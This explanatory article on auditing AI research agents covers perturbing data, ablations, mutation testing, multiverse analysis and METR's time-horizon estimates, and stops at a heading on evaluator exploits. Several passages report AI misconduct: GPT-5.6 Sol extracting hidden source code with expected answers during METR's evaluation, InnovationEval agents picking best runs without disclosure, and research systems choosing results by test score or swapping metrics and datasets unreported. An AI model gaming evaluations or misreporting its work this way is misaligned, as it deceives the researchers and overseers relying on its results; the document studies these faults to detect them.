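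Reading the code and changing the data catch different faults. A reader can find the line with a typed-in number and see if it has an innocent explanation, such as being a baseline score quoted from an earlier paper. But a reader who looks only for typed-in numbers can miss a script that loads an old result from a file. Changing the data would expose that script, but it could miss a typed-in number that the code uses only under certain conditions, such as when a calculation fails.

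### When nobody knows the right output

Accuracy is simple enough that an auditor can predict its exact new value for many changes to the data. But most scientific programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows in advance. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any way to tell whether an output is correct.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes metamorphic testing, a method that T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998. The tester transforms one input into another, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs have the right relation to each other (*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field). For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so a program that squares numbers should give the same output for both. The tester can check this without knowing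 what the square is.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, applied this idea to code that language models write for planning problems, such as choosing the cheapest mix of vans and trucks for a set of deliveries. The code describes the problem mathematically, and a program called a solver finds the best plan. Each number in the original problem has a role, such as a cost, a capacity or a requirement, and the role limits how the best result can respond when the number changes:

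- Raising a capacity can't make the best result worse, because the old plan is still allowed.
- Setting all requirements to zero should bring the cost to exactly zero.
- Swapping all the numbers that belong to two interchangeable products should leave the result unchanged.

In one example, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsens the best result from 3,540 to 3,890. This proves that the code is wrong, even though nobody has worked out the correct answer.

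These tests flagged none of the correct models and detected 56.1% of the core errors that the researchers had planted. They miss some errors, such as a missing limit that would not have affected the plan under any of the tested values. They can also miss a unit error, because if the code multiplies one cost by 100, the result still rises when that cost rises. Swapping two interchangeable products can expose this error, because only one has the inflated cost.

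The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that each number has the right role. A language model assigns the roles by reading the problem, and it makes mistakes. When Li and Hai checked the flagged models whose answers had matched the reference, only 23.2% of the flags came from real structural faults.

### When a correct number doesn't move

An earlier method for testing planning code changed an input to an extreme value and flagged the code if the result moved by less than 5%. In the comparison by Li and Hai, this method flagged 54.9% of the correct models. For example, if a factory has 500 machine hours available and the best plan uses 300, raising the limit to 600 should not change the result, so the method would flag a correct model. Li and Hai's own tests avoid this mistake because they only require that the result doesn't move in the wrong direction.

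Shuffled labels can mislead in the same way. Suppose the test set had 900 items in one class and 100 in the other, and the classifier assigned items to the classes in the same proportions. After a shuffle, an item's prediction and label would both be the larger class with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both be the smaller class with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the expected accuracy would be 82%. A script that printed about 82% would then be correct. The auditor has to calculate the expected accuracy for the actual test set rather than assume 50%.

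Other statistics are designed to be unaffected by some changes. A median stays the same when the largest value doubles, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on a column the classifier never uses. The effect of a small change can also be too small to distinguish from noise. Removing ten training items, for example, will probably change the accuracy less than switching to another random seed. An unchanged number is evidence of a fault only if the auditor had good reason to expect it to change.

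### Code that solves the wrong equations

A number can respond to the data and still be wrong. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, studied simulations that language models wrote for MOOSE, an open-source platform for problems such as heat flow. A MOOSE input file lists standard components, each of which adds a known term to the equations. A program can therefore reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones. The resulting score is

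fidelity = 1 − (weight of the failed checks) / (weight of all checks)

The checks cover the terms of the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, some coefficients, and whether the simulation changes over time. Missing or extra terms count more than wrong parameters.

Three models wrote input files for 220 problems and repaired the files using only the error messages from running them. After the repairs, 39% to 40% of all the files ran but had a fidelity below 0.85. Some repairs caused the low fidelity. A model might delete the component that produced the error, and if that component was the term for change over time, the file would run but solve a different problem. When the models instead received a list of mismatches between their files and the equations they had extracted from the task, the share fell to between 28% and 31%.

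Song and colleagues counted a file as running if it started solving or showed no error within two seconds, so some of these simulations might have failed later. But they ran 30 pairs of correct and faulty simulations to the end, and all of them converged, meaning the solver settled on an answer.

Changing the inputs would expose some of these faults. If the file leaves out a heat source, doubling the source will have no effect. If it solves for a steady state when the problem changes over time, changing the starting condition will have no effect. A wrong coefficient is harder to catch because the output still moves in the right direction. Such errors are also hard to catch with the fidelity score. The 12.5% of imperfect files with errors only in coefficients or material properties had an average fidelity of 0.94.

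Planted answers can also help check physics code. *Solver to System* (2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.7 that approved a wave simulation because its saved values matched the expected ones within tolerance, even though the program contained an extra force that violated conservation laws. An auditor could start the simulation with no wave. Nothing should move, so any motion would reveal a force that doesn't belong there, but the test would miss a force that acts only on existing waves.

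*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which a substance seemed to run out only because the equations for its movement failed to conserve it. The language model's physical explanations were plausible enough to hide the error. Switching off the chemical reaction would show whether the reaction or the movement equations caused the loss, because the total amount should then change only by what flows in or out.

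Automating checks like these seems worthwhile. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that automated checks of the numerical methods reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 test cases, though this is the developers' own figure.

The auditor's prediction can also be wrong. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an agent left a term out of an equation because the reference paper had left it out. Human review and extensive testing found the error, which automated checks alone had missed. An auditor who based the prediction on the same paper would predict the wrong result and pass the faulty code.

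### Does the agent's conclusion follow the data?

All the tests so far rerun the agent's code on different data, so they test the script. They can't show whether the agent based its conclusion on the script's output, because an agent can run a sound analysis and then report the conclusion it would have given anyway. To test that, someone has to give a new session of the agent the same task with different data.

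Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in single cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. They then made three altered versions of the data:

- The null version reorders the cells and genes and renames the samples, so the supported answer stays the same.
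- The withdrawal version removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- The flip version changes which answer the data support, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. This check also exposed faults in the benchmark. Of the 22 questions that such a statistic could decide, they dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer.

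Agents could still detect the edits from the files themselves. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Other files contained precomputed summaries that would have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li therefore used one program to write every version, including the original, with standard headers and without the summaries. Auditors who test a script also need to look for such summaries, because the script might read them instead of the edited data.

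One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in tendon tissue. All 16 runs correctly answered PECAM1 on the original data. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the files, all 16 still chose it, although three stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question. When the researchers instead swapped PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, only five runs switched to PAX7.

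The overall results were similar. The last column shows evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of runs in which the agent answered correctly on the original data, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and switched to the new answer after the flip.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
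| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, running Sonnet 5 | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

These reactions were not just random variation. The null versions changed the Claude agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents on the original data did.

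When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said so in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. This was partly because the questions had no option for insufficient data. When Zhang and Li added one, the agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never in runs with the original data.

A model can be reasonable in not following a flip, since a scientist might well suspect an error in data that contradict established biology. In one case, the researchers moved the activity of the gene RHO from the rod cells of the retina to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the data pointed to cones, decided that the RHO column was probably mislabelled, and answered rods. But in most runs where the model kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

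A further experiment suggests that prior knowledge was the main cause. On ten questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, but with data it hardly changed (94% before, 91% after). The share of runs that followed the flip rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but they often relied on memory when they recognised the genes.

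Most of this evidence concerns multiple-choice answers, but four problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, asked for numerical or statistical results from synthetic data. In one, swapping the case and control samples changed the correct answer from 2.40 to −2.40, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer from 1.87 to −1.87. Both of its answers were wrong, but they clearly came from the data.

The 41% average for the Claude agents probably exaggerates the problem for new research results, because no model can remember the accuracy of a classifier that nobody has trained before. But an agent may still expect its own method to beat the baseline. An auditor could test for this in the classifier example by lowering each of the five saved accuracies by ten points and asking a new session to write the results section. The mean would then be 72.6%, well below the baseline's 81.0%, so the session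 should report that the classifier lost. Repeating this over many sessions would also show how often the agent reports the best seed's accuracy, now 74.2%, as the mean.

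## Does the number survive changes to the code and the analysis?

A number that responds correctly to the data can still depend on the wrong part of the code, or on one analytic choice among many. An auditor can check for this by keeping the data fixed and changing the code. Removing a component tests whether it causes the result, and adding a deliberate bug shows whether the project's own tests would detect one. Running other defensible analyses shows how much the number depends on the author's choices.

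### Removing the part that gets the credit

Suppose the classifier report attributes its gain over the baseline to a new component. The baseline scored 81.0, and the full method averages 82.6 over five seeds. An auditor switches the component off, trains with five seeds again, and gets a mean of 82.4 with a similar spread. The means with and without the component differ by 0.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

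The 82.6 is still correct, but the explanation for it is doubtful, because 1.4 of the 1.6 points gained over the baseline remain when the component is removed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns of papers in which a new component is credited with results that come mostly from a well-tuned baseline.

The ablation doesn't prove the component is useless, either. With five seeds per version, the 95% confidence interval for its contribution runs from about −1.4 to 1.8 points. The auditor would need about 230 runs of each version for a gain of 0.2 points to be twice its standard error.

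Some papers start from the baseline and add components one at a time. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks for agents, includes a table in which the baseline scores 61.2, adding module A raises the score to 66.2, then adding B raises it to 67.2, and adding C to 67.7. The draft's intended message is that A contributes most. But the table shows B and C only on top of A, and if A and B fix the same errors, the module added first gets the credit for fixing them. Removing each module in turn from the full system would show how much the others can make up for its loss.

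An ablation also has to change only one thing. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that changes the method, the dataset and a hyperparameter together has observed a difference but hasn't tested its hypothesis. The setting that turns the component off also has to work. If the classifier's script never reads that setting, both versions run the same code, and the same seeds should give the same scores.

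Ablation, or switching off part of a model, can take effect and still remove the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive and a corrected program for switching off attention heads, which are small units inside a language model. The corrected program acts before the model combines the heads' outputs. The two programs' estimates of each head's importance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper recommends comparing each ablation with the removal of other heads, including some from the same layer, because removing almost anything may do some damage.

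*AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces a published baseline before removing components. This order helps because a drop in score is hard to interpret if the auditor's copy never worked properly. On three biology models, the agent was 93.3% accurate at identifying the components that mattered most.

Choosing what to remove is harder. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) asked language models to propose ablations from a paper's method section, or find those missing from a complete submission. The best system found 45% of the reference ablations on average. On ten papers, people had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.65, while the best model scored 0.42. The models seem to have lost few points for good ideas that the original authors never tried. Of 105 proposals from GPT-5.4, 58 matched the authors' ablations and only seven others were valuable.

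Wang and colleagues require their agent to run one ablation for every component in its research proposal, so omissions are visible. If an ablation is missing, the work can't receive fully validated status. The requirement doesn't cover components the proposal never lists, such as better tuning.

Agents can also use ablations to improve a method. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an agent that removes components, revises its idea based on the results, and then plans new ablations for the revised version. The new ablations matter because the earlier results came from a method that the paper no longer proposes.

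### Breaking the code on purpose

Passing tests are a reason to trust code only if they would fail on faulty code. Mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s, measures this by making small changes to a program and rerunning the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains the standard terms. Each changed program is a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if their output differs from their output on the original program, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

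Suppose the classifier project has a function that averages the seeds' scores, and its only test checks that five scores of 80 average to 80. A mutant that returns the maximum instead also gives 80, so it survives. If the report's 84.2 had come from such a mistake, the test would have missed it. A test with unequal scores, such as the planted values of 10 to 50 used earlier, kills the mutant.

Both tests run every line of the function, so they have the same code coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) therefore recommends using the mutation score rather than coverage to judge tests that language models write. But a surviving mutant doesn't always mean a test is weak. For example, adding the five scores in reverse order changes the code but not the mean, so no test should fail.

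When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests tend to miss whatever the agent didn't think of. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small software services and their tests. All its programs were correct, so the researchers ran the tests on reference programs with 46 planted faults.

The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests by a new session of the same model caught 95.4%. The new session wrote its first tests from the specification, without seeing the code, and added more after reading the code. Most of the additional faults it caught affected behaviour that the original agent had programmed correctly but never tested. GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, also caught 85.1%, but the study used only one model from each company, so it can't separate the effect of a verifier's independence from the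 effect of its ability.

The researchers' own test program was also faulty. It ran some of the verifiers' tests without their inputs, so 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct ones. The fault was discovered when the coding agent rejected the resulting complaints.

Language models can also write mutants that target the gaps in a test suite. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a model a correct program and its tests and asked for a faulty version that would still pass. The programs came from two collections of short programming problems, and 87.7% of the mutants on HumanEval and 79.1% on MBPP passed the existing tests but failed a stronger set. An auditor can use such mutants to find missing tests, but they also show that a model that has seen the tests can write faulty code that passes them.

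These studies used ordinary software, but a research project may have no tests at all. In that case, the auditor can change a line in the component that supposedly matters, rerun the code, and see whether the reported number changes. If it stays exactly the same, that line probably has no effect on the result. A high mutation score also doesn't show that the code measures the right thing, because the tests can contain the author's misunderstanding.

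### Running the other defensible analyses

Analysts must decide which records to exclude, how to define the outcome and which statistical model to use. Several options are often defensible, and the published number comes from one combination of them.

In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, in which one team runs all the defensible versions of an analysis itself. In 2020, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues described the specification curve, a plot that sorts the estimates by size and shows the choices behind each one.

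For the classifier, an auditor might vary whether to drop near-duplicate test items, when to stop training, and how much to tune the baseline. Two options for each would give eight versions of the gain. If the gains ranged from −0.3 to 1.7 points, the 1.6-point gain from the reported method would be correct but close to the most favourable result.

Agents make this much cheaper. An earlier study of financial markets took 343 researchers about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a version with 150 Claude Code agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours. The agents tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one fund. On trading volume, agents that measured dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the answers.

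Written reviews from other agents hardly reduced the spread. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those measuring dollars switched to shares and 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars, which suggests they were imitating more than analyzing.

The agents also explored fewer methods than people did. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the relative changes that 58% of the human teams chose, although their instructions may have encouraged this. When Gao and Xiao repeated the task with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted shares. Agreement among a hundred copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that a result is robust.

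The wording of the prompt matters too. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 agent analyses of three datasets, of which 67% passed an AI audit for validity. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with a prompt that encouraged a search for support than with the most sceptical prompt. Removing the analyses that failed the audit narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that even identical settings can produce different analyses.

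Since many agents mostly rediscover the same choices, Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the choices and another judges which options are valid. A program then runs the valid combinations. They applied it to ten published management, finance and economics studies, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. The system reproduced the original estimates in all ten. It then ran 1,755 alternatives and counted a conclusion as surviving if the effect kept its sign and was statistically significant. Four of the papers show how much the results varied:

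| Paper | Alternatives | Same sign | Same sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The survival rate is not the probability that a finding is true. It counts near-identical alternatives separately and ignores any that the agents failed to propose. It can also understate the evidence for a finding. Only 30% of Paper A's alternatives were significant on their own, but a test of the whole set found a significant effect (p = 0.035). For Paper J, the rate overstates the evidence, because only one of the 91 surviving alternatives passed a placebo test, which checks that no effect appears before one could have occurred.

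The alternative analyses need auditing as well. Agents reviewing the code for the ten papers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major errors. One program contained an invalid procedure that was labelled as a randomisation test and would have produced plausible numbers.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted number that depends heavily on such choices. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits the curve

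P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains a mistake that it corrected on 3 March. The program was supposed to choose the *h* and β that best fitted the attempts, but it maximised 10 times the measure of fit minus β², and this penalty made every curve too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, for example, its curve reaches 50% at 8 hours with β = 1 and at 9.3 hours with β = 0.9.

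Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, even though none of the attempts or their scores had changed. Rerunning the old code would have reproduced the old values.

METR then tried other defensible analyses. The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
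|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

METR considers the adjustment for task lengths very uncertain. Most of the alternatives lowered the estimate but stayed within its confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction. Long tasks are a particular weakness because, according to METR's January 2026 description of the suite, only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those.

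When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its success rate. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

A different kind of choice affected METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some attempts, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon with these attempts counted in three ways:

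| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

This time the curve's formula stayed the same but its input scores changed. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure lowers the model's success rate on that task, and counting it as a success raises it. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, so the remaining data constrained the curve only weakly there.

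METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. They also measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing score by any means, which isn't what the time horizon is supposed to measure. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve.

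### Should agents try to refute their own claims?

METR tested its own number, and *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that this should be the norm for claims that agents help to produce from existing data. Fa and Culjak argue that coding agents do well because tests reject bad programs quickly, whereas an agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no such check. In their view, further analysis mostly adds plausible explanations that only new experiments can rule out. They therefore want every result to come with the best attempt to refute it, and they want reviewers to use agents to attack a paper's main claim.

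Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals to show how easily agents can find support for a claim. The first agent had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression. It reported that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second had to find no association and reported an effect close to zero (p = 0.855).

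These results conflict less than they seem. The second agent gave its result per 1 nmol/L. In the first agent's units, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's −0.045. The second analysis was too imprecise to refute the first, which comparing only the p-values would not show.

Fa and Culjak answer the objection that the proposal would cost too much by arguing that if agents can produce analyses for almost nothing, they can produce refutations just as cheaply. Gao and Xiao's study, at $28 to $96 per paper, supports this for statistical work on existing data. The argument is weaker when each check needs a long training run, as with the 230 runs per version that the classifier's ablation would take, and weaker still when each check needs a laboratory. POPPER, which Fa and Culjak give as an example of a working system, designs a series of tests that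 could falsify a hypothesis but runs them only on existing databases. People also have to judge the refutations, which takes time even if the computing is cheap.

A deeper objection is that someone has to decide which alternatives are defensible. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad's criticism that most multiverse analyses don't justify their alternatives and that uncurated ones can become "black holes". Attempts to refute a claim have the same problem. The second vitamin D agent was told to find nothing and found nothing, so an agent with hundreds of alternatives to choose from could probably find one that seems to refute a sound claim.

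Gao and Xiao reduce this risk by having a separate agent rate every option before anyone sees an estimate. It rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. But the results then depend heavily on the agent's ratings. In Paper C, 95% of the alternatives had the published sign but only 3% were also significant, and the agent had rejected the paper's own method of calculating standard errors. A reader who considers that method defensible has little reason to accept the 3% figure.

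Fixed lists of choices can also leave out important ones. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs didn't fit the prepared categories. Their own system, ForkSCOPE, extracts the choices from the code that agents wrote and links each to the relevant lines, but a person still decides which choices are acceptable.

It therefore makes sense to agree on the most important checks before running any of them, and to have someone other than the original agent propose some. For the classifier, these checks might include removing the new component, tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, and running the baseline with five seeds instead of one. The extra seeds would take only four more runs and, if the baseline varies as much as the classifier, would cut the standard error of the 1.6-point gain from about 1.2 points to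 0.7.

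## How are selected results and exploited scoring rules found?

Every check so far starts from the number the agent chose to report. That number can come from the right run, stay the same on a rerun and respond correctly to changed data, yet still give a false impression of the method. To detect this, an auditor has to look beyond the reported run. The table shows where to look for four common faults.

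| Fault | Trace in the code or logs | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many runs | Launch commands, run numbers or result files that the report never mentions | Runs launched with runs reported |
| Test data in training | Items that occur in both sets, or training steps that read the test set | Training items with test items |
| Unsuitable metric | Scores that the evaluator computed and the report omits | The metric in the task, the plan, the code and the report |
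| Exploited evaluator | Code that reads the evaluator, or output that scores well but breaks the task's rules | The output with the rules that the evaluator doesn't check |

### The best of five runs

If five runs are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The classifier's standard deviation is 1.08 points, so its best run would be 1.3 points above the mean on average without any real improvement. The best seed is actually 1.6 points above the mean, which is not unusual.

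The expected advantage grows with the number of runs:

| Equally good runs | Expected advantage of the best, in standard deviations | In points, for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.7 |

A baseline that the agent ran only once gets no such advantage. If the new method were exactly as good as the baseline, the best of its five runs would beat the single baseline run five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest.

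Reporting the best of five seeds as their mean makes the report's 3.2-point gain look far more convincing than it is. Assuming the baseline varies as much as the classifier, two equally good methods would produce a gain that large about once in 300 comparisons if 84.2 were a mean of five seeds, but about once in 15 if the agent picked the best of the five.

Reporting the best of several runs is legitimate if the agent chooses it using a validation set, which is data kept separate for such decisions, and uses the test set only once, at the end. An auditor therefore needs to know which scores the agent saw when it chose. If the agent deleted the weaker results, the execution log may still contain the commands that launched those runs, and the computing bill may show, for example, five times the processor time that one run needs.

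### Selection on every dataset

InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models have never seen. The target in the first version was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Recent models achieved at best 15% of that technique's gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

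The agents' own reports were more optimistic. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise the findings on selection from Owen's full report (2026). The agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Without the selection that fell outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained. This evidence comes from one human technique, so it can't give a general rate.

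Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates the average score more than picking one run for all of them. Suppose the agent in the classifier example had tested its five runs on three datasets, with independent noise of 1.08 points on each. The best run's average would be about 0.7 points too high, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Taking the best score on each dataset would inflate the average by about 1.3 points, and probably no single run would have achieved all three scores. Provenance records make this easy to spot, because they will link one row of the results table to several runs.

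Agents also select among analyses. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses reruns of an agent to estimate how strongly it favours statistically significant analyses, and corrects the p-value accordingly. On a question about the effects of immigration, agents tried various specifications and chose the more significant ones more often. Their instructions had no apparent effect on which analyses they selected. In 13 of 20 reruns, an agent with a prompt designed to induce a pro-immigration bias still led with the same analysis, which found negative effects. An auditor who looked only for a slanted prompt would have missed the selection in this case, although Bertran and colleagues found large effects of prompt wording in their own experiment.

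### Research systems that choose by test score

Selection can also be part of a research system's design. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and selecting results after the fact. They invented a new task so that no model would have seen it in training. The systems had to build a classifier that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

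Both systems have a reward function that compares finished experiments and selects the one to report or develop further. Luo and colleagues collected five experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. If the reward functions did not use test scores, the selections should have stayed the same.

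| Experiment chosen | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Test scores clearly influenced the choices of both systems, and influenced AI Scientist-v2 much more than Agent Laboratory. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in their papers. In the original projects, the same experiment was best by every measure, so a system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice. The amount of inflation depends on how many similar candidates the system compares.

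An auditor can find this fault without any statistics, by checking whether the code passes test scores to the component that picks the winner.

Choosing easy benchmarks is harder to spot because it happens before the first run and leaves no losing runs to find. Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with coded names and in random order, and asked for four. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without those scores. But only about a third of its research plans named any of the datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of runs, whatever they were. The auditor has to compare the chosen datasets with those on offer, so the log needs to include the full list.

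### Test data in training

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process. In the simplest case, the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose 100 of the classifier's 1,000 test items were also in its training data and it labelled all of them correctly. A mean accuracy of 82.6% on the full test set would then correspond to 80.7% on the other 900 items. The auditor would have to rescore the baseline on the same 900 items before comparing the two, since the baseline's training data may also have included the other 100.

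Comparing hashes of individual items finds exact duplicates, but finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. Other leaks are visible only in the order of steps in the code. A script may calculate the averages for rescaling its inputs from the whole dataset before splitting off the test set, or it may stop training when the test score peaks. A linter, a program that searches code for known faulty patterns, can flag some of these leaks, but it can't detect that two files with different names contain the same items.

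Luo and colleagues used a check that doesn't require reading the code. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, chosen at random. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70% on the full test set, and it can't reliably do better without access to the flipped labels.

Neither AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. AI Scientist-v2 still exceeded the limit in five runs, scoring 100% in three of them, and Agent Laboratory exceeded it in one. The systems had evaluated their classifiers on only part of the data or on datasets they had generated themselves, and some of the papers did not disclose this.

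The limit exposed these substitutions only because the scores exceeded it. In another run, Agent Laboratory used a synthetic dataset and reported 66%, below the limit of 70%. A very small excess is also weak evidence. On a subset of 500 items, chance would move the score by about two points, which could explain Agent Laboratory's 71% against a limit of 70%.

### A metric that doesn't fit the question

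If 900 of the classifier's 1,000 test items belonged to one class, a program that always named that class would be 90% accurate without learning anything. The 90% figure would still be traceable and reproducible. An auditor can catch this by checking what score a trivial method would get, or by computing the accuracy for each class.

It is harder to tell whether an agent chose a metric because it made the result look better. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable weighted accuracy metrics, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. The researchers could lower either metric relative to the other by flipping labels on the sequences with the most shapes or the most colours. An opportunistic system would report whichever metric was higher.

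When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower than the colour metric. When the prompt listed the colour metric first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three. The shape metric was higher in those three runs, but three cases are too few to suggest a strategy of reporting the higher score, and the order of the metrics in the prompt explains far more of what the system reported.

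AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both metrics that the task specified, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither and used something else, such as the training loss. A reader of one of those papers would have no reason to suspect the substitution, so an auditor needs the original task description to notice it.

### Solutions that exploit the evaluator

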